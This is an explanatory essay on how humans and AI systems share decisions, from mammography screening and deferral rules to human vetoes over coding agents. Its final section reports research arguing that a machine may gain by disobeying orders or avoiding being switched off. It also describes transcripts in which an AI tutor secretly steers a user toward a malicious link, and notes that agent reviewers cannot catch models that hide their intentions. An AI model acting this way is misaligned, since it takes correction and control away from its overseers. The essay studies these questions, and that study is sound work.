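An experiment can separate distrust of AI from differences between the cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had a total of 95 cancers. For each case, they randomized whether the radiologist saw a first opinion from an AI or from another radiologist, and whether the radiologist knew the source.

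When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the radiologist corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a human. Most of these corrections removed false flags, which the AI raised more often than the human first readers. The radiologists also corrected more errors when they knew whether the opinion came from the AI or a human (19.1% against 13.6%). But they dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. Final decisions were right less often after an AI opinion than after a human one (80.8% against 85.0%), because the extra scrutiny did not remove all of the AI's additional false flags. Some suspicion of the AI was therefore justified, though it led the radiologists to miss a few cancers. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

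### When radiologists follow a wrong answer

Radiologists can also trust an AI too much, especially when it finds nothing. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced UK screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The test set included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

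On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (ten cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six). Eye tracking showed that readers stopped to look at fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 against 0.47). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers concluded that readers searched less when the AI had not marked the right area.

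Even on the 14 healthy women whom the AI had falsely flagged, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used the AI. One explanation is that this AI displayed a score from 0 to 100 with each mark, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. Only two did so when the AI marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10.

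Another explanation is that the readers recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer, the second time. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the AI had no effect. The experiment can't rule this out because every reader worked without AI first, and no group read the cases twice without it. The drop in sensitivity is large enough that the AI probably caused much of it, but ten readers and 14 cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

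The test set also contained far more AI errors than real screening does. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the AI missed 13 of 115 cancers, and the human readers found all 13 because they did not see the AI's opinion until the consensus discussion. If seeing it earlier had reduced their success by the same proportion as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, they would have missed about six of the 13, offsetting more than half of the ten cancers that only the AI found.

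Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues asked six breast radiologists to assess 200 examinations, and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before forming their own view, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they judged the case first, they still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. Adding a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI roughly halved both rates.

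Because radiologists often differ by one category anyway, some of the 36.1% may be mistakes that they would have made alone. The 33.9% is stronger evidence, since those radiologists had already given the right answer. It also casts doubt on a common remedy. In Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*|

One researcher's first advice to trainees is to form their own reading before looking at the AI's. In his own experiment, that order made almost no difference to how often they followed a wrong answer.

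Wrong AI suggestions also mislead experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and others, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

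These experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, which is uncommon in practice. According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate with ordinary AI support than alone. With AI support, they also spent more time looking at areas that contained a tumour.

The same habit may lead radiologists both to dismiss an AI's correct flags and to miss what it fails to flag. They check the areas it marks, where most marks are false, and search the rest of the image less carefully, where there is usually nothing to find. In Meyer's terms, their compliance is low and their reliance is high. This suits ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, but it fails in the cases where the AI or the radiologist could correct the other's mistake.

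Taib and colleagues suggest that AI makers should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But a lower cut-off would produce more marks, and Warren and colleagues found that the cancers arbitrators dismissed already had more false marks around them than other cancers did. More marks also slow readers down. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas.

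## Can the weaker judge be consulted only where it helps?

A radiologist who sees an AI's opinion has to decide each time whether to trust it, and often decides badly. Deferral can avoid this by setting a rule in advance for which cases go to a person, so the person never has to weigh two opinions. The results depend heavily on that rule.

### Learning when to defer

A company can learn such a rule from data. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing this problem, known as learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether the classifier or the human will judge the case. Together they should make the following sum as small as possible:

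P(case kept and classifier wrong) + P(case deferred and human wrong).

The best rejector defers in each case where the human is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Suppose a company handles three kinds of payment, and the system and the clerk have their usual overall accuracies of 95% and 80%.

| Kind of payment | Number | System right | Clerk right | Errors if the system decides | Errors if the clerk decides |
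|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 850 | 98% | 80% | 17 | 170 |
| New supplier | 100 | 87% | 75% | 13 | 25 |
| Changed bank details | 50 | 60% | 90% | 20 | 5 |

The rejector should send the clerk only the payments with changed bank details. Errors then fall from 50 to 35, which raises accuracy to 96.5%, and the clerk reads one payment in 20. Each routine payment sent to the clerk by mistake adds 0.18 errors on average, so about 83 of them would cancel the gain.

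Mozannar and Sontag train both functions as one model by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. In training, "defer" counts as correct whenever the human was right. They prove that the ideal model scores each answer by its probability and "defer" by the human's chance of being right, with each score divided by the sum of them all. For a payment with changed bank details, the two answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the human has a 0.90 chance of being right. Dividing by 1.90 gives scores of 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, so the model defers. For a routine payment the scores are 0.54, 0.01 and 0.44, so the model decides.

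A simpler method is to train the classifier on its own, train another model to predict when the human is right, and follow the classifier or the human, whichever is more likely to be right. A classifier trained this way uses part of its limited capacity on cases that the human will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag's method has a version that leaves the cases the human gets right out of the classifier's training. In 200 simulated datasets where the human was very good at one group of cases, that version was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the simpler method. On real tweets, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

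Another test used people's labels for photographs of animals and vehicles. These labels were right 95.2% of the time. After learning from 5,000 photographs with human labels, the combination was right 96.3% of the time and the simpler method was right 95.1% of the time, no better than people alone.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out that a person can beat the best possible classifier only by using information the classifier lacks. The rejector lacks that information too, so it has to use visible signs, such as changed bank details, to learn when the clerk is likely to know more. If the clerk sees only what the system sees, deferring to the clerk won't improve on a good enough system.

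The rejector also needs a record of the clerk's decisions on payments whose true status is known. Because human decisions are scarce, *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes ways to choose which cases a person should label. Its guarantees assume that some combination of classifier and rejector makes no errors. Learning from an individual's record is hard. In the bail study, the estimates were too noisy to pick out the judges who overrode the algorithm well.

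Routing can also make decisions less fair. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets as hateful or offensive was 22.6 points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. They paired it with a simulated human who was equally accurate on all tweets and had a gap of only 3 points. With the simpler routing method, the combination had a gap of 44.9 points, and their own method did not reduce it significantly. A company therefore has to check the combined decisions for bias, even if it has checked both judges.

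### Sending the human what the system is unsure about

If the system reports its confidence, the company can send the clerk every payment where that confidence is below a threshold. In the bell-curve model, the threshold should be 80%, because the clerk is right 80% of the time. About 9% of payments fall below it. The system is right on only 66% of those, and they include about three of the five errors it makes per 100 payments. Sending them to the clerk raises accuracy from 95% to 96.2%.

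This is the same accuracy as when the clerk votes on every payment and software combines the vote with the system's confidence. The clerk's vote can change the decision only on those 9% of payments, so the company loses no accuracy by leaving the clerk out of the rest.

The gain requires that the system be less confident where it is wrong, and that the person be more accurate than the system on the cases where it is unsure. If the system's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, sending the clerk 9% of payments would lower accuracy to 93.6%.

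In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether the requirements hold for a language model. They gave the same questions to about 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small model. Some questions required expert knowledge, fact-finding or reading a long story, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952.

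The model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority of the people 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true effect of that size.

Routing could add little, because the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model was right and people were wrong on about 28% of the questions, so a routing rule had to avoid about three harmful handovers for every helpful one.

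The model's confidence did not reliably show when it was right. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best measure of confidence had an AUC of 0.81 for telling right answers from wrong ones, though part of that may come from telling hard tests from easy ones. On the transcripts, no measure did noticeably better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). In one set of transcripts, the model was right only 59% of the time but stayed highly confident. Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes what each level of confidence means without separating right answers from wrong ones.

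Even when low confidence correctly marked hard questions, people were often no better at them. On the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence for their type, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, so people did know some answers that the model didn't, but those questions could not be identified from low confidence alone.

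Xu and colleagues also tried sending people only parts of a question. The model split each question into smaller ones, answered those on which it was at least 80% confident, and gave the rest to a person. This method helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but it got every test transcript wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the case into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none of them addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

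The people in the study were not experts, and experts might have been right on many more of the questions the model got wrong. It may also be better to decide when to consult people by the kind of case than by confidence. In one set of transcripts, people caught assistants that manipulated the user socially, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the answers, so it would still need testing on new transcripts.

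### Calling a second person when the first disagrees with the machine

Disagreement can replace confidence as the signal that a case needs more attention. The hybrid confirmation tree, the form of arbitration that Berger and colleagues proposed, consults a third judge only when the first two disagree. Its result is the same as a majority vote among all three, because a third vote can't change the outcome once two agree.

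Suppose each human is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and all errors are independent. The formulas that Berger and colleagues derive then simplify to:

- accuracy of the tree: h² + 2h(1 − h)m
- human judgements per case: 1 + h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)
- accuracy gained over a majority vote of three humans: 2h(1 − h)(m − h).

The tree therefore beats three humans exactly when the machine is more accurate than they are. In the payments example, the tree is right 94.4% of the time and uses 1.23 human judgements per payment. Three clerks, with the third called only to settle a disagreement, are right 89.6% of the time and use 2.32. The tree beats the machine alone only if the machine's odds of being right are lower than the square of a human's odds. With clerks who are 80% accurate, the machine would have to be less than 94.1% accurate.

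Berger and colleagues tested the tree on existing answers from six datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. It beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 points (rearrest) to 10.4 points (one of the skin cancer sets), using 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat majority votes of 15 people. But in every dataset it was less accurate than the machine alone, even where the machine was only slightly better than a person.

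The main reason is that people tend to make the same mistakes. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with the machine, even after accounting for accuracy. Suppose the second clerk repeats the first clerk's answer half the time. When the first clerk is wrong and the system is right, the second clerk sides with the system only 40% of the time instead of 80%. The tree's accuracy falls from 94.4% to 87.2%. Three clerks related in this way would do worse, at 82.4%.

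The tests may overstate how well the tree works, because the people whose answers Berger and colleagues used as tie-breakers did not know there was a tie. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists who discussed flagged cases recalled women much less often if only the AI had flagged them than if only a colleague had. Still, an organisation that can't let a machine decide alone would get better decisions from the tree than from one person or three people, provided the machine is better than the organisation's people.

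The machine's cut-off also lets an organisation choose which errors to avoid. A payment needs approval from both clerks if the machine flags every payment, and from only one if it flags none. Cut-offs in between give intermediate results, which two clerks can't achieve without a machine.

### Filtering out the cases the AI is sure about

Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria compared several such rules on the same 149,105 past breast screenings, using an AI they had developed. Two readers normally assess each screening there, and a third reads it if they disagree. The researchers simulated replacing one of the first two readers with the AI. They also simulated a filter, in which the AI recalls the most suspicious cases, clears the least suspicious, and leaves the rest to the usual readers. In a third arrangement, the AI sends the 90% of cases with the lowest scores to a single reader.

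| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Needless recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | 79.8% | 96.0% | | | |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | | | |
| AI replaces one reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | 33 more | 354 fewer | 48% fewer |
| AI filter | 81.7% | 96.6% | 25 more | 779 fewer | 81% fewer |
| One reader for low scores | 77.2% | 95.7% | 35 fewer | 425 more | 46% fewer |

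The AI alone missed more cancers than the usual readers, but the filter did better than those readers with about a fifth of the human work. The filter lets the AI decide alone only when its score is very low or very high, because those scores are the most reliable. Sending low-scoring cases to one reader made results worse, because the AI did nothing except remove a reader. MASAI sorted cases in a similar way and found more cancers, but its radiologists also saw the AI's marks.

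These figures assume that the AI did not influence the readers. The researchers then simulated readers who changed some of their decisions to match the AI's. In one version readers did so only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third regardless of whether it was right.

Replacing one reader was robust to deference because only the third reader saw the AI's answer. Sensitivity would have fallen below that of usual reading only if that reader had deferred to the AI in more than roughly 30% of disagreements, whether regardless of who was right or just when the AI was wrong. The filter was more vulnerable, because if its readers always deferred, it would lose nearly all of its advantage and its results would approach those of the AI alone.

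Results varied most when low-scoring cases went to one reader, because every reader could see the AI's opinion. If readers deferred to the AI in half of the disagreements in which it was right, and in no others, sensitivity rose to about 83%. If they did so only when it was wrong, sensitivity fell to about 73%. For a radiologist working alone, by contrast, deferring to the AI regardless of who was right improved the results, because this AI was better than the average reader.

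The estimated gain from replacing a reader is probably too high. The simulation assumed that the third reader would recognise 97.5% of the cancers that reached arbitration, the rate for past cases in which one human reader had seen something suspicious. Cancers that only an AI flags are likely to be harder to confirm. In the London study of arbitration, people rejected enough of the AI's correct flags to remove most of its lead. The filter's results depend less on this assumption, since its readers see only the cases in the middle and the simulation used their original decisions.

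### What each rule needs, and how it fails

| Rule | Needed in advance | When the cases change |
|---|---|---|
| Learned deferral | The clerk's answers on many cases with known outcomes | Cases still go to the clerk by the old pattern |
| Confidence threshold | Lower confidence where the system errs, and a person who does better there | Confident errors never reach the clerk |
| Confirmation tree | A machine at least as accurate as the people, whose errors are not too alike | A person still sees every case |
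| AI filter | Two cut-offs, tested on recent cases with known outcomes | Errors at both ends of the scale are final |

Suppose a new scam makes up 10 of every 1,000 payments. The system confidently approves all 10, and clerks would recognise 80% of them. With a confidence threshold, the clerk judges about 90 payments, none of them scams, and all 10 scams go through. Learned deferral fails in the same way unless the scam resembles payments that already go to the clerk. In the confirmation tree, the first clerk flags 8 of the 10 and the second confirms about 6 of those, if their errors are independent. This takes more than 1,200 judgements, over 13 times as many as with the threshold.

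A company can reduce this weakness by also sending the clerk a random sample of the payments that the system would have decided alone, but this finds new problems slowly. With a 5% sample, the clerk would get one of these scams for about every 2,000 payments, and might still miss it.

Learned deferral can also become outdated when the clerk leaves, even if the payments stay the same, because the rejector has learned that clerk's strengths. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* mentions work on deferring to a population of experts, which would help a company with high staff turnover.

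A change of equipment is most dangerous for the AI filter, because nobody looks at the cases it decides. In the silent London test of Google's system, an old cut-off made it flag two to three times as many women as the first human readers did. If the upper cut-off of a filter were wrong in the same way, the programme would recall healthy women whose mammograms no radiologist had seen. An error in the lower cut-off would be harder to notice, since some of the cancers the filter missed might not come to light for years.

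## Does a human veto over a more capable AI make it safer?

When a filter lets an AI system decide the clearest cases alone, nobody catches its mistakes in them. Many people would not accept that from a system that can delete a company's records or empty its accounts, even if checking every action made the average decision worse. They see a human veto as insurance, accepting small daily losses from delays and blocked good actions to prevent a rare loss that nobody could undo.

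### When a veto works as insurance

A very rare disaster becomes likely if a system acts often enough. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a company's records each time it acts. Over a million actions, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A reviewer who has to approve every action and catches 80% of the disastrous ones would reduce that chance to 18%.

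Under the break-even condition, a veto is worth having if the losses it prevents exceed the value of the good actions it blocks plus the cost of reviewing. Suppose a disaster costs $5 million, a good action is worth $20 and each review costs $1. Without a reviewer, disasters cost the company an average of $5 per action, so the agent is worth $15 per action. The table compares this with two reviewers, one who stops 80% of disasters and 5% of good actions, and one who stops 10% of both.

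| Average value per action | No reviewer | Reviewer who stops 80% and 5% | Reviewer who stops 10% of both | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster costs $5 million | $15 | $17 | $12.50 | $0 |
| A disaster costs $50 million | −$30 | $8 | −$28 | $0 |

When a disaster costs $50 million, the second reviewer lowers the average loss from $30 to $28, but the company would lose nothing if it switched the agent off.

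A reviewer who stops bad actions no more often than good ones does no better than one who stops actions at random. Stopping actions at random gives a result, before review costs, that always lies between running the agent unchecked and not running it at all, so one of those two options is at least as good as the veto, however large the stakes. Higher stakes strengthen the case for a reviewer who can tell bad actions from good ones, or for not running the agent, but they never justify a reviewer who stops actions at random.

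People buy insurance partly because they prefer a small certain cost to a small chance of ruin. A company may reasonably treat a ruinous loss as worse than its dollar amount suggests for the same reason. Stopping the agent at random would reduce the risk of such a loss, but giving the agent fewer tasks would too, and it would let the company choose which ones to drop.

A human veto costs less if it covers only the actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface were irreversible. That estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, Claude, which judged each action without seeing the whole task. If all the disasters were among those 0.8%, the first reviewer in the example could check eight actions in 1,000 instead of all of them. Reviews and wrongly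 blocked actions would then cost about two cents per action instead of $2, with the same protection.

### A machine that gains by asking

A veto is no use if the machine can get around it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, the machine's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide whether to stop it.

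Suppose a machine can delete someone's old files. It estimates a 90% chance that she will be glad of the space, which has a value of 1 to her, and a 10% chance that she will lose something she needs, which has a value of −5.

- If it deletes the files at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it asks, and she always knows what is best for her, she allows the deletion in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.9.

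If the person never errs, asking her first raises the value of every bad outcome to zero and leaves the good ones unchanged. Asking is therefore never worse than acting without asking or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. The machine needs no separate instruction to accept being stopped, because her decision gives it information that is useful for its goal.

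Real people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 36%. If the machine is 99% sure that she will be glad, e has to be below about 5%. This is the break-even condition again, with the machine's beliefs in place of the true frequencies. An overconfident machine will therefore not ask, just as a company that underestimates fraud will not use a clerk. A completely certain machine expects no benefit from asking anyone, and expects a loss from asking a person who sometimes errs.

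Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as always a fault. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also derive a formula for the case where the machine's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from asking is

σ² · r − |μ| · k,

where r is how fast the person's chance of allowing the action rises as its value rises, averaged over the machine's belief, and k is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. If she stops the machine at random, r is zero, and asking her is like waiting to see whether lightning strikes.

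In the formula, greater uncertainty (a larger σ) gives the machine more reason to ask, but in the simulations the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. When it was more uncertain than that, it accepted oversight more readily but chose worse actions, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on assumptions that a real machine may not meet. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people want. The model also assumes that the person can judge the plan as well as the machine can. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. For instance, the machine may know that the old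 files carry a virus but have no way to tell her. She would refuse the deletion if asked, so she would be better off if the machine deleted the files without asking. This case matters most here because a more capable AI will often know things that its overseers don't.

### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives orders of every kind, including orders to stop, from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order.

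Suppose a manager tells a machine which of two suppliers to use for each purchase. She cares only about price, but 20% of the time she misreads the quotes and picks the more expensive supplier. A machine that always obeys gets 80% of purchases right. One that studies her orders can work out that she is trying to save money and then choose the cheaper supplier every time, which means disobeying one order in five.

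Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, a machine that acts on its best estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys her. The two do equally well only if she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the machine can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns her preferences more slowly because her orders are a poorer guide to them.

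The proof assumes that the machine's model of the manager's preferences includes everything she cares about. Suppose she also cares about delivery dates, which the machine doesn't record, and they make the more expensive supplier the better choice for 30% of purchases. The machine still picks the cheaper one every time, so it is now right 70% of the time, which is worse than obeying her.

In simulations, machines whose models left out things that people cared about could do worse than obedient ones, and they disobeyed more often than they should have. Machines whose models also included irrelevant things did better than obedient ones, and they erred towards obeying. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too much in the model rather than too little.

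They also propose a test for whether a machine's model is incomplete. Almost any sensible order is the best choice under some set of preferences, so a machine that has seen only one order should be able to find preferences that explain it. If the machine often can't, its model probably lacks something, and the machine should obey. In the simulations, a machine that used its first ten orders for this test did better than an untested one when its model was incomplete, and just as well when the model was complete. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

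A human veto requires a machine to obey only the person's objections, not every order. A designer can therefore build a machine that accepts every order to stop but questions orders to act. This works only where stopping is safe, so it would not work for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

### How people answer when AI agents ask permission

AI coding agents provide a large test of the human veto. They write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for approval before doing anything risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

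A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since nearly all the commands may be harmless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by a separate AI model blocked 89% of the same commands.

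To judge a veto, one also needs to know how often it stops ordinary commands.

| | Dangerous commands stopped | Ordinary commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 13.6% | about 3% |
| People, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | about 3% |
| Automatic check | 89% | about 0.4% |

The comparison is rough because the 3% is the share of all requests that real users rejected, some no doubt for good reasons, while the 0.4% comes from an earlier test on commands that Anthropic's employees had run. Still, the average tester was about 4.5 times as likely to stop a dangerous command as users are to stop an ordinary one, so the veto was better than random stopping. After 50 requests, the ratio was less than two.

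The testers also added little to the automatic check. It missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or 5%. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's. Giving these testers a veto over every command the check approved would therefore have been barely better than stopping commands at random.

These testers were not protecting their own work, and a developer whose customer database was at risk might check more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. When its engineers first described the automatic check, they admitted that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems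 themselves.

Results from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks, and an AI model graded the harm.

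OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer method in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask a person in the other 3, so people received 3 requests instead of 720. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. OpenAI did not publish how many of these test cases people would have refused, so its data can't show whether the change made the agent safer.

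These calculations assume that the system doesn't choose its errors to get past the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, and a tired human who sees only one line of code is unlikely to do better.

Many developers had given up their veto before these changes. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to missing or uninformed user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

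Knowing about problems with agents doesn't seem to make people more careful when approving their actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because frequent users may both hear of more problems and approve more casually.

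People object much more often when asked about what they want. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of single requests. Rejected plans aren't necessarily dangerous, so this doesn't show that people are good at spotting risks in plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers also stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that requests to approve a single command, the most common kind, also give users the least information.

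Experienced users of Claude Code seem to check fewer of its commands but still stop it when it goes in the wrong direction. According to Anthropic, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%.

### Reasons for a veto that don't depend on accuracy

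One reason someone might want a human veto, even if it made decisions slightly worse, is legitimacy. A person who is refused bail may accept the refusal only from somebody with the authority to make it, however accurate the machine is. But a veto adds legitimacy only if the person who holds it has that authority and really considers the case, which a developer who approves a command after a glance does not do. The veto over an AI agent also usually belongs to its user, while the harm may fall on customers or strangers who never chose that user to protect them. An automatic rule that the public has openly examined and approved, as Green proposes for government algorithms, may be more legitimate than one official's discretion.

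A second reason is accountability. In *Running auto mode in production*, a piece on Anthropic's own site, Vorwerck (2026) interviews engineers who use the automatic check. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto goes back to checking every step when the agent works on live systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let the agent message other people without his approval. He objects to a machine acting for him in his dealings with other people, so greater accuracy would not resolve his objection.

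Green's warning that a human overseer may end up only taking the blame applies here too, because the paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. A company could instead assign responsibility to whoever decided what the agent may do unsupervised, because that person had the time and information to choose well.

A third reason is that people change their minds about what they want. Even a machine that has learned someone's goals perfectly from her past behavior may not know what she will decide tomorrow. She is not the weaker judge of that, so the argument against giving a weaker judge a veto doesn't apply. For example, Anthropic found that about 5% of people's interruptions of Claude Code were to change the requirements partway through a task.

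One could build this concern into the machine's objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a machine that aims to preserve people's ability to reach whatever goals they may have. Because people make mistakes, it would have reason to ask them for confirmation. It would also commit to responding predictably to commands, since people can plan better when they know how it will react.

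One objection to a human veto is that some changes of mind should be resisted. The person may be exhausted or under a fraudster's influence, or the orders may come from a thief with a stolen password. A veto may also let one user reverse a group's decision. A waiting period or a second signature can help with orders to start something irreversible, but delaying an order to stop defeats its purpose. If the aim is to let people change direction, they need to be able to see what the machine is trying to do, stop it at any time and give it a new goal, but they don't need to approve hundreds of separate commands.
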